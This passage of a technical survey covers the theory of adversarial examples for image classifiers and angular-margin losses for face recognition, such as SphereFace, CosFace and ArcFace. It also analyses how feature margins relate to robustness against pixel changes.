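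"Adversarial Spheres" also studies a network whose hidden units square their inputs, because its decision boundary can be written exactly. The boundary is an ellipsoid, Σ αᵢzᵢ² = 1, where the zᵢ are the input's coordinates after a rotation. The sum of the zᵢ² is 1 on the inner sphere and 1.69 on the outer one, so the network classifies every point on both spheres correctly only if every αᵢ lies between 1/1.69 (about 0.59) and 1. After training on 50 million points, all 500 coefficients were in this range. After training on one million, more than 300 were outside it, yet the network made no errors on 20 million random test points.

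For example, suppose half the coefficients are 1.2 and the other half are 0.4, so that all 500 are wrong. A random point on the inner sphere has about half its squared length in each group of coordinates, so the sum is close to 0.8 and the network classifies the point correctly. It makes an error only if more than three quarters of the squared length is in the first group, which happens for fewer than one point in 10¹⁶. But an attacker can bring a typical point to that threshold by rotating it 15 degrees, a distance of about 0.26.

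Training doesn't necessarily remove such errors. When Gilmer and colleagues started the squaring network from a perfect solution, further training lowered the average loss but produced adversarial examples within 1,000 steps. Greater confidence on typical points lowers the loss, and the errors are too rare to affect it.

The spheres are 0.3 apart, so no classifier can resist every l2 change larger than 0.15. The ReLU network's errors on the sphere were slightly farther away on average, at a distance of 0.18, but they are still errors on the data, which a perfect classifier would avoid.

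Gilmer and colleagues conclude that, on this dataset, lowering the error rate is the only way to make a classifier substantially more robust. The bound doesn't carry over directly to images, because images, unlike points on a sphere, vary more in some directions than in others. For MNIST, they placed a hypothetical set of errors covering 1% of the data along the direction in which digits vary most, which put the errors at an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so a classifier on MNIST could be much more robust without being more accurate.

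### What the general theorems assume

Shafahi and colleagues extended the argument to the cube of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Take a class c to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. A random image from that class is then either mislabelled or within l2 distance ε of a different label with probability at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε),

where U is the highest density of the class relative to a uniform distribution over the cube. For a class spread evenly over the cube, U = 1, and at ε = 1 the probability is 99.97%, whatever the number of pixels.

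Real images are far from evenly spread. If a class used only half of each coordinate's range in a space the size of CIFAR-10's, U would be 2³⁰⁷², and the theorem would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18.4. The usual l2 budget is 0.5, and two random points in this cube are only about 22.6 apart. If the data lie exactly on a lower-dimensional manifold, the density is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply. Shafahi and colleagues themselves argue that the distribution of the data, rather than its dimension, is the main cause of vulnerability.

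Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, avoid this problem by assuming that a smooth generator produces the images. It takes d independent normal variables and turns them into an image, and its Lipschitz constant is L. If no class accounts for more than half the images, then for any classifier the share of images within distance η of another label is at least

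1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η² / (2L²)).

At η = 2L, this is 83%. The changed images also come from the generator, so they stay on the data manifold.

Whether 2L is a small change depends on d. Fawzi and colleagues scale the images so that their typical length is about √d. With L = 1 and d = 10,000, a change of length 2 is 2% of the image's length. With d = 10, which is realistic for MNIST, it is nearly two thirds. The theorem therefore implies small adversarial changes only if images vary smoothly in very many independent ways. Because the theorem covers every classifier, it would also apply to human vision. Fawzi and colleagues infer that if human vision resists small changes, no smooth generator with many inputs can describe natural images.

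They also relate errors on the manifold to errors off it. Suppose a classifier gives the right label to every manifold point within r of an image on the manifold, and is then modified to first replace each input with the nearest manifold point. If an attacker moves the image by less than r/2, the moved image is less than r/2 from the manifold, so its replacement is less than r from the original image and gets the right label. In principle, then, someone who knew the manifold could make a classifier at least half as robust off it as on it.

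Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the concentration argument beyond spheres and cubes to other spaces. As *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) summarizes it, the result requires the data distribution to be concentrated under the distance that limits the attacker. Image distributions may not meet this condition. Isoperimetric inequalities can also be applied to a network's weights instead of the data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses one on the set of rotations to prove that random convolutional ReLU networks of any constant depth have adversarial examples. The proof covers only random networks, so it doesn't show that trained networks must be vulnerable.

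### Classes that are far enough apart

Yang and colleagues (2020) replied to claims of inevitability that, in common image collections, pictures of different classes are farther apart than the usual budgets. If two classes are at least 2r apart, their decision axis resists every change smaller than r. A classifier can have this boundary without its score changing quickly anywhere, for example if the score is

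(distance to class B − distance to class A) / 2r.

Moving an input by t changes each distance by at most t, so it changes the score by at most t/r.

*A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) summarizes the conclusion drawn from this kind of separation, which is that accuracy and robustness conflict because training methods don't stop the score from changing too fast near the data. But the separation of photographs in a collection is only indirect evidence about the classes. The classes also contain photographs nobody took, so they may come closer together than the samples do.

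The bound of Gilmer and colleagues is also consistent with separated classes. Their spheres are separated, and a perfect classifier for them exists, but the bound applies to classifiers that mislabel a small share of the data, as real image classifiers do. The practical difficulty is learning the separating function from a limited number of examples.

### Sparse sampling and errors on the manifold

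Khoury and Hadfield-Menell object that the training points cover the two spheres too sparsely, and the geometry supports this. With about 25 million training points on the inner sphere, a new point is typically about 1.2 from the nearest one, which is not much closer than a point chosen at random. Their condition for a nearest-neighbour classifier to be robust requires a training point within 0.3 of every data point. Covering the inner sphere that densely would take more than 10²⁶⁰ points.

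From this point of view, errors on the sphere are ordinary failures to generalize from too little data. On CIRCLES, where the training points are dense, they come from the space around the data. Gilmer and colleagues' bound holds however the training points were sampled, so the dispute is about why the errors exist, not how close they are. Density alone doesn't explain why they exist, since the ReLU network still made errors after training on 50 million points, while the squaring network learned the spheres perfectly from the same number because its boundary could only be an ellipsoid.

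Image datasets fall between the two experiments. They have far fewer dimensions than the spheres and are sampled far more sparsely than the circles, so both kinds of error are likely. Stutz, Hein and Schiele found both in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. Zhang and colleagues describe on-manifold errors as a cause of ordinary classification error. Removing them should therefore improve both accuracy and robustness, while removing off-manifold errors may not change accuracy on real data.

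Zhang and colleagues made this division precise. They define the normal risk as the share of data that an attacker can get mislabelled by moving straight off the manifold, and the in-manifold risk as the share for which moving along it is enough. For budgets below a limit set by the manifold's shape, they prove that

adversarial risk(ε) ≤ ordinary error + normal risk(ε) + in-manifold risk(2ε) + nearby-normal risk(ε).

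The 2ε arises for the same reason as the factor of two in Fawzi and colleagues' result. The last term covers points that are safe in both ways but have a neighbour on the manifold with an error directly above it.

The bound would be false without this term. For example, the data might lie on a line, with thin needles of space just above it that the classifier labels wrongly. If the needles are narrow enough, almost no data point has one directly above it, so the normal risk is close to zero. If they are also close together, an attacker can reach one from any data point by moving diagonally. Zhang and colleagues prove that the adversarial risk can be 100% while the ordinary error and in-manifold risk are zero and the normal risk approaches zero. Training a classifier to resist only perpendicular changes is therefore safe only if it removes those errors at every point of the manifold, in which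 case the last term also disappears.

### The dimension of what a network accepts

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) consider the dimension of the set of images that a network accepts as members of a class, rather than the dimension of the data. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class and define it as all inputs to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. They argue that if this set is spread through most of image space, every image is close to it, including images of other classes.

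To sample the set, they start from random noise with every pixel value equally likely. They repeatedly change the image to raise the class probability, keeping pixel values within their allowed range, and stop when the probability passes the threshold. They collect up to a million samples and estimate the dimension of the samples in two ways.

The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal directions:

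(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ².

If the samples vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in the rest, the ratio is 20. The other estimate divides each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. The median quotient is 1.41 on a two-dimensional surface and 1.04 in 20 dimensions. A million samples are too few in high dimensions, so this estimate is only a lower bound on the dimension.

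They also studied CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared space and scores each pair by the cosine of the angle between them. For CLIP, the set contains all images with a cosine of at least 0.6 to a caption such as "a photo of a cat". Natural images usually reach about 0.3.

| Network and images | Input dimensions | Participation ratio, natural images | Participation ratio, network's set | Neighbour estimate, natural images | Neighbour estimate, network's set |
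|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 | about 20 | at least 500 |
| CLIP, small images of cats | 3,072 | 10 | 2,650 | 21 | at least 412 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 | not measured | not measured |
| CLIP, scenes such as bedrooms | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 | about 45 | at least 3,450 |

The sampled images look like noise. With CLIP, a caption of random letters gave a set of images with about the same dimension as a meaningful caption did. Since CLIP's score is already a cosine, comparing angles doesn't by itself keep noise out of a class. Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch between networks and people exponential, meaning that networks assign exponentially many images to a class with high confidence when people would not.

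These figures measure how widely the samples spread. Strictly, the set has as many dimensions as the input space for almost any network, because an image just above the threshold can usually be changed slightly in any direction and stay above it. The participation ratio also depends on where the search begins. A million samples of pure noise have a participation ratio of about 3,063 in CIFAR-10's space and about 131,000 in ImageNet's. The ordinary networks' figures are almost the same, so the search probably stopped soon after it left the noise. Those two measurements are good evidence that noise lies close to every class, but little else about the set can be learned from them.

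### Dimension and robust accuracy

Salvatore and colleagues repeated the measurement on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. The more robust networks had sets of lower dimension. In the most robust ones, the participation ratio fell to about 250, still far above the value of 10 for natural images. The pattern was similar on ImageNet.

In a few cases, the samples began to look like real objects. For a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the recognizable samples were of a horse, a dog and a deer, from sets with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. For a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, the ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016, and no samples were recognizable.

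They also measured the squared distance between the search's random starting point and its end point. It was about 600 for the sets of lowest dimension and approached zero for those of highest dimension. Searches that started from natural images of other classes gave slightly shorter distances and a similar ranking of networks. But distance and dimension are not independent here, because samples that move only a short way keep the wide spread of the noise they started from, so their participation ratio is almost certain to be high.

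The fixed threshold may also exaggerate the trend. Robust networks usually give the correct class a probability of 60% to 70% on test photographs they label correctly, while ordinary networks often give it 95% or more. A threshold of 0.9 therefore excludes typical photographs from a robust network's set but not from an ordinary network's. Lower confidence could shrink the robust network's set even if both networks had the same boundaries.

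The causal argument comes from a toy model in which the set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre in a D-dimensional cube. The difference between two random pixel values has variance 1/6. The D − d directions that lead off the ellipsoid therefore contribute (D − d)/6 to the expected squared distance from a random point. Along the ellipsoid's own directions, the point is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part beyond the ellipsoid's edge counts. With R as the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii, the total is about

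(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

In a simulation with D = 3,072 and radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance fell from about 500 at low dimension to about 50 at full dimension. The formula gives only about 11 at full dimension because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.

Raising the dimension shrinks the distance in this model, but the distances are still much too large to explain adversarial examples. A squared distance of 50 is a change of length about 7, while the largest possible change with an l∞ budget of 8/255 has length 1.74. These are also distances from random points, which may be far from any photograph.

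The evidence from trained networks is correlational, because Salvatore and colleagues compared existing networks, none of which had been trained to lower this dimension. Adversarial training may lower the dimension and raise robust accuracy separately, for example by making the class probabilities change more slowly. Training networks with a penalty on the dimension would directly test whether lowering it raises robust accuracy.

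High dimension alone doesn't make a classifier vulnerable. The robust classifier for the two circles accepts points arbitrarily far off their plane in hundreds of directions, yet it resists any change smaller than 1. Vulnerability depends on whether the accepted region comes close to data of the other class. The title's claim that solving adversarial examples *requires* lowering this dimension is therefore stronger than the evidence supports.

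### How the boundary curves around an image

Other researchers have measured the boundary directly around real images. In a series of studies beginning in 2016, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues linked vulnerability to the boundary's curvature, or how sharply it bends. They examined universal perturbations, which are single changes that fool a network on many images, and the nearest errors in random subspaces. In 2018 they described a network's class regions as connected but not convex and showed that boundary curvature can help detect adversarial examples.

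At each point, a boundary in n-dimensional space has n − 1 principal curvatures, one for each of n − 1 mutually perpendicular directions along it. A curvature is zero if the boundary is flat in that direction, positive if it bends around the image and negative if it bends away. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) argues that several earlier formulas for these curvatures were wrong. One formula, from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis, uses a matrix that is supposed to remove the component perpendicular to the boundary, but it does so only if the gradient has length 1. If the gradient has length 2, the matrix multiplies that component by −3.

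Paiton and colleagues took 100 CIFAR-10 test images and searched for the shortest change to each that altered the label a network gave it. They then searched for the shortest such change perpendicular to the first, and continued until they had 50 perpendicular directions per image. An ordinary ResNet-50 mislabelled every image after a change of l2 length 0.5 or less in each of the first ten directions. A network adversarially trained with an l2 budget of 0.5 had an accuracy at that length of 65.4% in the first direction and 87.2% in the tenth.

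The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly with each added direction, and it stayed short in most random directions between them. This contradicts the suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. A linear classifier couldn't produce this pattern. With ten classes, it has only nine flat boundaries between an image's class and the others, so this search could find at most nine perpendicular directions that reach a boundary. The network's boundary stays close in at least 50 perpendicular directions, which fits the dimpled manifold model better than a single tilted plane.

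Curvature was measured on 50 of the images, in ten directions each. At every boundary point, some curvatures were positive and others negative. On average, the ordinary network's boundary bent away from the image. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter and farther from the image, and the training method affected both properties much more than the architecture did.

This supports the link between curvature and vulnerability that Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed, but it doesn't show that curvature causes vulnerability, because adversarial training changes both the boundary's curvature and its distance from the data. A flat boundary can also pass very close to the data, as it does in tilted linear classifiers.

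## Angular losses from SphereFace to ArcFace

A network's decision boundary is hard to control directly in input space, but the training loss can control how far the training images' feature vectors lie from the boundary in feature space. Starting in 2017, face-recognition researchers developed a family of losses that use angles to control this distance. They wanted to recognize people who were not in the training set, rather than to resist attacks.

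A face-recognition network first learns to classify photographs of thousands of people, with one class per person. Its final layer has class vectors only for those people, so engineers discard it after training. To compare two photographs of people outside the training set, the system computes the cosine of the angle between the photographs' feature vectors and treats the photographs as showing the same person if the cosine exceeds a threshold.

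*SphereFace* (Liu, Wen et al., 2017) aimed to make the largest angle between the features of two photographs of the same person smaller than the smallest angle between those of different people. A single threshold would then separate the two cases perfectly. Ordinary classification allows two people's features to be almost identical if they lie just on either side of a boundary, and one person's features to be far apart if they lie on the same side.

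### Removing lengths from the score

With its bias b_l included, the logit of class l is

‖W_l‖ ‖z‖ cos θ_l + b_l,

where θ_l is the angle between the feature vector z and the class vector W_l.

When class vectors differ in length, the boundary between the classes shifts towards the shorter one. With no biases and two equally long class vectors 90 degrees apart, the boundary is 45 degrees from each. If the first vector is twice as long as the second, the boundary is where 2 cos θ₁ = cos θ₂, which is 63.4 degrees from the first, so the first class gains about 18 degrees only because its vector is longer.

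Liu and colleagues found that class vectors tend to be longer for classes with more training images. A vector's length therefore partly reflects how often a person appears in the training set, which doesn't help the network recognize people outside that set. Weight normalization removes this effect by dividing each class vector by its length. The biases in a trained face network were mostly near zero, so Liu and colleagues dropped them too.

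The length of the feature vector affects the probabilities and the loss, but not the predicted label. The original SphereFace loss did not constrain this length.

### Multiplying the angle

With unit class vectors and no biases, the network correctly classifies a photograph from class 1 when θ₁ < θ₂. Liu and colleagues made this harder during training by multiplying the angle to the correct class by a whole number m. Their loss, A-Softmax, requires

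cos(mθ₁) > cos θ₂,

or mθ₁ < θ₂ as long as mθ₁ is at most 180 degrees. For photographs from class 2, it requires mθ₂ < θ₁.

In the example with class vectors 90 degrees apart, a feature between them has θ₁ + θ₂ = 90. The training boundary for class 1 is 90/(m + 1) degrees from its class vector, which is 18 degrees for m = 4. The boundary for class 2 is also 18 degrees from its own class vector, leaving a gap of 54 degrees between the two classes. In general, the gap is (m − 1)/(m + 1) times the angle between the class vectors.

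The cosine of mθ can't serve as a training score for every angle, because it rises again once mθ passes 180 degrees. With m = 4, a feature perpendicular to its class vector would score cos 360° = 1, the same as a perfectly aligned one. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the cosine for the correct class with

ψ(θ) = (−1)ᵏ cos(mθ) − 2k, for θ between kπ/m and (k + 1)π/m,

where k runs from 0 to m − 1. This flips every rising piece of the curve and shifts each piece after the first down to meet the one before. For m = 4, ψ falls steadily from 1 at 0 degrees to −1 at 45, −3 at 90 and −7 at 180. The full loss for a photograph of class y is

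−log [ e^(‖z‖ψ(θ_y)) / ( e^(‖z‖ψ(θ_y)) + Σ e^(‖z‖cos θ_j) ) ],

where the sum covers all the other classes j. Setting m = 1 gives the ordinary softmax loss with unit class vectors and no biases.

### How large the multiplier has to be

Liu and colleagues worked out which values of m could satisfy their criterion. Let Θ be the angle between two class vectors. Class 1 can extend Θ/(m + 1) from its vector towards class 2. On the far side, a feature at angle θ₁ from its own vector is Θ + θ₁ from the other, so the condition mθ₁ < Θ + θ₁ lets the class extend as far as Θ/(m − 1). For the widest spread within a class to be no larger than the gap between classes,

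Θ/(m − 1) + Θ/(m + 1) ≤ (m − 1)Θ/(m + 1).

This simplifies to m² − 4m + 1 ≥ 0, so m must be at least 2 + √3, or about 3.73. If the two class weight vectors are 90 degrees apart and m = 4, each class can spread over 48 degrees, and the gap between the classes is 54 degrees. With m = 3, each class can spread over 67.5 degrees, which is more than the 45-degree gap.

With many class vectors spaced evenly around a circle, each class has a neighbour on both sides and can extend only Θ/(m + 1) in either direction, so the bound becomes m ≥ 3. Liu and colleagues chose m = 4, which meets both bounds. The calculation covers only training photographs that fully satisfy the loss, and the criterion may still fail for people outside the training set.

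In practice, the networks didn't train against the full margin. Untrained features start roughly perpendicular to their class vectors, where ψ is −3 instead of 0, and this makes training difficult. Liu and colleagues therefore mixed the two scores,

(λ cos θ + ψ(θ)) / (1 + λ),

starting with a very large λ and lowering it gradually. In most of their face experiments they stopped at λ = 5. In the 90-degree example, this puts the training boundary at about 34 degrees instead of 18. The gap is then about 21 degrees, while a single class can spread over more than 34, so the loss no longer enforces the criterion that motivated it.

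### Results on three face benchmarks

The margin still improved face recognition considerably. Liu and colleagues trained a 64-layer network on CASIA-WebFace, a public collection of 494,414 photographs of 10,575 people. They tested it on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) and YouTube Faces. The task in LFW is to decide whether the two photographs in each of 6,000 pairs show the same person. YouTube Faces has 5,000 pairs of videos.

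| Training loss | LFW accuracy | YouTube Faces accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 97.88% | 93.1% |
| A-Softmax, m = 1 | 97.90% | 93.2% |
| A-Softmax, m = 2 | 98.40% | 93.8% |
| A-Softmax, m = 3 | 99.25% | 94.4% |
| A-Softmax, m = 4 | 99.42% | 95.0% |

Normalizing the class vectors and dropping the biases made almost no difference here, so nearly all of the improvement came from the margin, which reduced the number of misclassified pairs on LFW from about 127 to about 35.

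MegaFace is harder because the system has to find a person's matching photograph among a million photographs of other people. SphereFace put the right match first in 72.7% of searches, compared with 54.9% for ordinary softmax. When Liu and colleagues set the threshold so that only one in a million pairs of different people passed as the same person, SphereFace accepted 85.6% of genuine pairs, compared with 65.9% for ordinary softmax.

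Part of SphereFace's improvement over standard networks came from removing the ReLU that those networks often apply to the last hidden layer. The ReLU replaces negative values with zero, which keeps all features within 90 degrees of one another. Removing it raised a small four-layer network's LFW accuracy from 95.13% to 96.37%. With the other changes and m = 4, accuracy reached 98.20%.

### Fixing the length of the features

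If feature length is not fixed, the network can lower its loss without improving any angle. Suppose that a feature is 40 degrees from its own class vector and 50 degrees from the only other one, and that the loss has no margin. The loss is 0.26 at length 10 and 0.002 at length 50, although the feature points in the same direction. *CosFace* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) points out that when a feature fails the margin, the network can reduce the loss by shrinking the feature instead of turning it.

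Feature normalization removes both shortcuts. *L2-constrained Softmax Loss for Discriminative Face Verification* (2017) added a layer that divides each feature vector by its length and another that multiplies the result by a constant. NormFace, also from 2017, normalizes both features and class vectors and drops the biases. Its motive, according to *Inspecting class hierarchies in classification-based metric learning models* (2023), was to make training match testing, where face-recognition systems already normalized features before comparing them. Every logit then becomes

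s · cos θ_l,

where the scale s is the same for all images.

Without this scale, the probabilities could vary only slightly, because a cosine lies between −1 and 1. With 10,575 classes and s = 1, even a feature that coincided with its own class vector and pointed directly away from all the others would give its class a probability of only 0.07%.

Wang and colleagues derived a minimum for s. If C class vectors are as far apart as possible, any two of them have a cosine of −1/(C − 1). For a feature exactly on its class vector to get a probability of at least P,

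s ≥ ((C − 1)/C) · log[(C − 1)P / (1 − P)].

For a probability of 90%, this gives about 4 with ten classes and 11.5 with 10,575. Real features don't lie exactly on their class vectors, so a useful scale is larger, and Wang and colleagues used 64.

Normalization also increases the influence of photographs with short feature vectors on training. The same change turns a short vector further than a long one, so short features receive larger gradients. *Additive Margin Softmax for Face Verification* (2018) notes that low-quality photographs usually have short features, and that normalization therefore gives these photographs more weight in training.

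### Subtracting from the cosine or adding to the angle

CosFace keeps the angle as it is and subtracts a margin m from the cosine for the correct class:

s(cos θ_y − m).

*Additive Margin Softmax for Face Verification* independently proposed the same change. The score falls steadily as the angle increases over its whole range, so the loss doesn't need a piecewise function or mixing with ordinary softmax.

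The margin affects training even on photographs that the network already classifies correctly. Take a feature 40 degrees from the weight vector of its own class and 50 degrees from that of the only other class. At s = 64, its loss without a margin is 0.0004, so training barely moves it. Subtracting a margin of 0.35 from the cosine for its own class raises the loss to 14.5.

Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, add the margin to the angle instead:

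s · cos(θ_y + m).

ArcFace takes the arccosine of the normalized score to recover the angle, adds the margin m, takes the cosine of the result and multiplies by s. On a sphere of radius one, an angle in radians equals the distance along the surface, so the margin is a fixed distance. Deng and colleagues set m to 0.5 radians, or 28.6 degrees.

For class vectors 90 degrees apart, the CosFace boundary is where cos θ₁ − m = cos θ₂. This boundary is 36.9 degrees from the class vector with m = 0.2, which Wang and colleagues used in a small demonstration with eight people, and 30.7 degrees with m = 0.35, which they used for their face models. The ArcFace boundary is where θ₁ + 28.6° = θ₂, which is also 30.7 degrees from the class vector. The table shows that these last two boundaries coincide only at this separation. Each entry gives the angle from a class vector to its training boundary, followed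 in brackets by the gap between the two classes.

| Training loss | Class vectors 60° apart | 90° apart | 120° apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 30° (0°) | 45° (0°) | 60° (0°) |
| SphereFace, m = 4 | 12° (36°) | 18° (54°) | 24° (72°) |
| CosFace, m = 0.2 | 18.5° (23.1°) | 36.9° (16.3°) | 53.4° (13.3°) |
| CosFace, m = 0.35 | 9.5° (41.0°) | 30.7° (28.7°) | 48.3° (23.3°) |
| ArcFace, m = 0.5 | 15.7° (28.6°) | 30.7° (28.6°) | 45.7° (28.6°) |

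Wang and colleagues criticized SphereFace because its gap shrinks when two class vectors are close together, which is likely for people who look alike. CosFace's gap grows in that case, and ArcFace's stays the same.

A margin can also be too large for training to satisfy. With eight people and two-dimensional features, the closest class vectors are at most 45 degrees apart, so even features exactly on their class vectors can't all achieve a cosine margin above 1 − cos 45°, or 0.29. Higher-dimensional features leave more room, but Wang and colleagues' face network still failed to train with m above 0.45. Its accuracy rose as m increased to 0.35, then levelled off.

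### Separating the effects of normalization and margin

Trained on the same data with the same 64-layer architecture, CosFace put the right match first in 77.11% of MegaFace searches, compared with 72.72% for SphereFace. Wang and colleagues also tested A-Softmax with normalized features, which scored 75.42%. More than half of CosFace's advantage therefore came from fixing the feature length, and the rest from the different margin. On LFW, CosFace scored 99.33% and the original SphereFace 99.42%, a difference of only about five pairs.

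Normalization without a margin can reduce accuracy. Deng and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CASIA-WebFace with several losses. They tested it on LFW and two harder sets: CFP-FP, which compares frontal with profile views, and AgeDB-30, which compares photographs taken at different ages.

| Training loss | LFW | CFP-FP | AgeDB-30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 99.08% | 94.39% | 92.33% |
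| Normalized, no margin | 98.56% | 89.79% | 88.72% |
| SphereFace, m = 1.35 | 99.11% | 94.38% | 91.70% |
| CosFace, m = 0.35 | 99.51% | 95.44% | 94.56% |
| ArcFace, m = 0.5 | 99.53% | 95.56% | 95.15% |

Without a margin, each class vector was on average 44 degrees from the centre of its own class's features. ArcFace reduced this to 14 degrees. For new people, ArcFace mainly made each person's features more compact. On LFW, the average angle between a photograph's feature and the centre of that person's features fell from 34 to 28 degrees. The average angle from one person's centre to the nearest other centre rose by only one degree, to about 67.

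With a larger network and 5.8 million training photographs, ArcFace reached 99.83% on LFW and 98.02% on YouTube Faces. On MegaFace, it put the right match first in 81.03% of searches, compared with 80.56% for a CosFace network trained on the same photographs. Deng and colleagues then found many wrong labels in MegaFace, and correcting them raised the scores to 98.35% for ArcFace and 97.91% for CosFace. This gain of about 17 points was far larger than the difference between the two margins.

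### What SphereFace-R repaired

In *SphereFace Revived* (2021), Liu, Wen and colleagues returned to multiplying the angle. They estimated that mixing A-Softmax with ordinary softmax had reduced the original multiplier, m = 4, to an effective value of about 1.4. The multiplier doesn't have to be a whole number, so they could use such values directly. For class vectors 90 degrees apart, m = 1.4 puts the training boundary at 37.5 degrees.

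SphereFace-R also replaces the piecewise function, which multiplies the angle exactly only up to 180/m degrees, with one of two alternatives. The first uses cos(mθ) up to that angle and holds the score at −1 beyond it. The second leaves the correct class's score at cos θ and raises the scores of the other classes to cos(θ/m). Both give the same training boundary when the angles are small, but the second multiplies the angle exactly over the whole range.

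A further change made training more stable. The network computes the margin as usual for the loss but treats it as a constant for the gradient. The gradient for each angle then has the same simple form as in CosFace, and the multiplied margin affects only how much weight each photograph gets. On a validation measure restricted to very low false-match rates, this raised the second version's score from 36.6% to 62.7% with normalized features. The original SphereFace function improved from 46.0% to 61.4%.

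To test whether feature length contains useful information, Liu and colleagues compared leaving it free, fixing it at s, and adding a penalty t(‖z‖ − s)² that encourages lengths near s without enforcing them. The table gives the share of searches on the corrected MegaFace in which the right match ranked first. The networks trained on VGGFace2 (3.1 million photographs) had 20 layers, and those trained on MS-Celeb-1M (5.8 million) had 64.

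| Training loss | Feature length | VGGFace2 | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| NormFace | fixed | 76.81% | 89.24% |
| CosFace | fixed | 81.38% | 98.05% |
| ArcFace | fixed | 83.80% | 98.45% |
| SphereFace | free | 85.55% | 93.04% |
| SphereFace | fixed | 85.44% | 98.16% |
| SphereFace-R, first version | fixed | 83.39% | 98.03% |
| SphereFace-R, first version | penalty | 89.17% | 97.42% |
| SphereFace-R, second version | fixed | 85.15% | 98.04% |
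| SphereFace-R, second version | penalty | 89.10% | 97.93% |

On the larger and noisier MS-Celeb-1M, all the losses with a margin and a fixed feature length scored within half a point of one another. SphereFace scored five points lower because it left the length free, and NormFace scored about nine points lower because it had no margin. The exact form of the margin therefore mattered much less than having one and fixing the length. On the smaller, cleaner VGGFace2, the penalty worked best, which suggests that feature length can be useful when the training photographs are good.

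### Angular losses in current face recognition

Kim, Jain and Liu (2025), in *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition*, report that margin-based softmax losses produce most of the best results. Accuracy on LFW often exceeds 99%, so researchers have turned to harder tests with low-quality images. Some newer losses bring back feature length as a measure of image quality. MagFace encourages longer features for better photographs, and AdaFace uses feature length to adjust the margin so that unrecognizable faces harm training less. The 2017 SphereFace loss normalized only the class vectors, although Kim and colleagues credit it with normalizing features as well.

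The margin applies only during training. If the network keeps its final layer and is used as an ordinary classifier, it picks the class with the smallest angle, so the boundary in the 90-degree example returns to 45 degrees. If a training photograph's embedding just met SphereFace's nominal margin at 18 degrees, it would have to rotate another 27 degrees to change the label, a straight-line distance of about 0.47 on a unit sphere.

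Wang and colleagues call CosFace more robust than a loss without a margin because a small perturbation near the boundary is less likely to change the decision. Their argument concerns changes to the feature vector, but an attacker changes the pixels. None of SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace has a term that limits how far a small change to the pixels can rotate the feature vector. All three were benchmarked on ordinary photographs of new people, not on images altered by an attacker.

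## Whether separated features alone resist attack

The protection a wide angular margin gives against pixel changes depends on how quickly the features change as the input varies.

### From a feature margin to a safe distance between inputs

Let u be the feature vector scaled to length one, and let every class vector W_l have length one too, so that cos θ_l = W_l·u. Classes y and j tie where (W_y − W_j)·u = 0, which is a plane through the centre of the sphere. The distance from u to that plane is

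m_j = (cos θ_y − cos θ_j) / ‖W_y − W_j‖.

The feature margin of an image with label y is the smallest m_j over all other classes j. It doesn't depend on the scale s, because multiplying both cosines by s doesn't change where they are equal.

Now suppose that the map from the input to u has Lipschitz constant L, with distances measured in l2. A change δ to the input then moves u by at most L‖δ‖₂, so the label cannot change as long as

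‖δ‖₂ < (smallest m_j) / L.

When ten class vectors are equally spaced, any two have a cosine of −1/9, an angle of 96.4 degrees. For a feature exactly on its own class vector, the numerator of m_j is 1 + 1/9 = 1.111 and the length of W_y − W_j is √(2 + 2/9) = 1.491, so the margin is 0.745. No other arrangement of ten classes gives every class a larger margin. With equal spacing, increasing the number of classes to 1,000 lowers the margin only to 0.707.

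On a 32 by 32 colour image, an l∞ budget of 8/255 allows an l2 change of up to 1.74. The margin covers all such changes only if L is at most 0.745/1.74, or about 0.43. The network would then have to shrink distances between inputs by more than half and still keep the features of different classes 1.49 apart, which is possible only if images from different classes are at least 3.5 apart. With an l2 budget of 0.5, L can be as large as 1.49.

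This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a network can exceed the limit on L and still be robust. The feature must stay on the sphere, where the nearest tie is 0.816 away, and this raises the limit from 0.43 to 0.47. The l∞ budget is also a cube, and only its corners are 1.74 from the image. Robustness at a given image depends on how fast the features change within the budget around it, which may be much slower than the fastest change anywhere in the input space.

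### Short feature vectors turn more easily

Normalization affects L as well. If the raw feature vector z changes by a small amount dz, the normalized vector u = z/‖z‖ changes by

du = (dz − (u·dz)u) / ‖z‖.

The subtraction removes the part of the change that only stretches or shrinks z, and the division magnifies the rest when z is short. A sideways change of length 1 turns a feature vector of length 20 by about 3 degrees and one of length 2 by about 27 degrees. Low-quality photographs usually have short feature vectors, so their vectors are easier to turn if their raw features change as fast as those of other photographs. If z can come arbitrarily close to zero, L may have no finite value.

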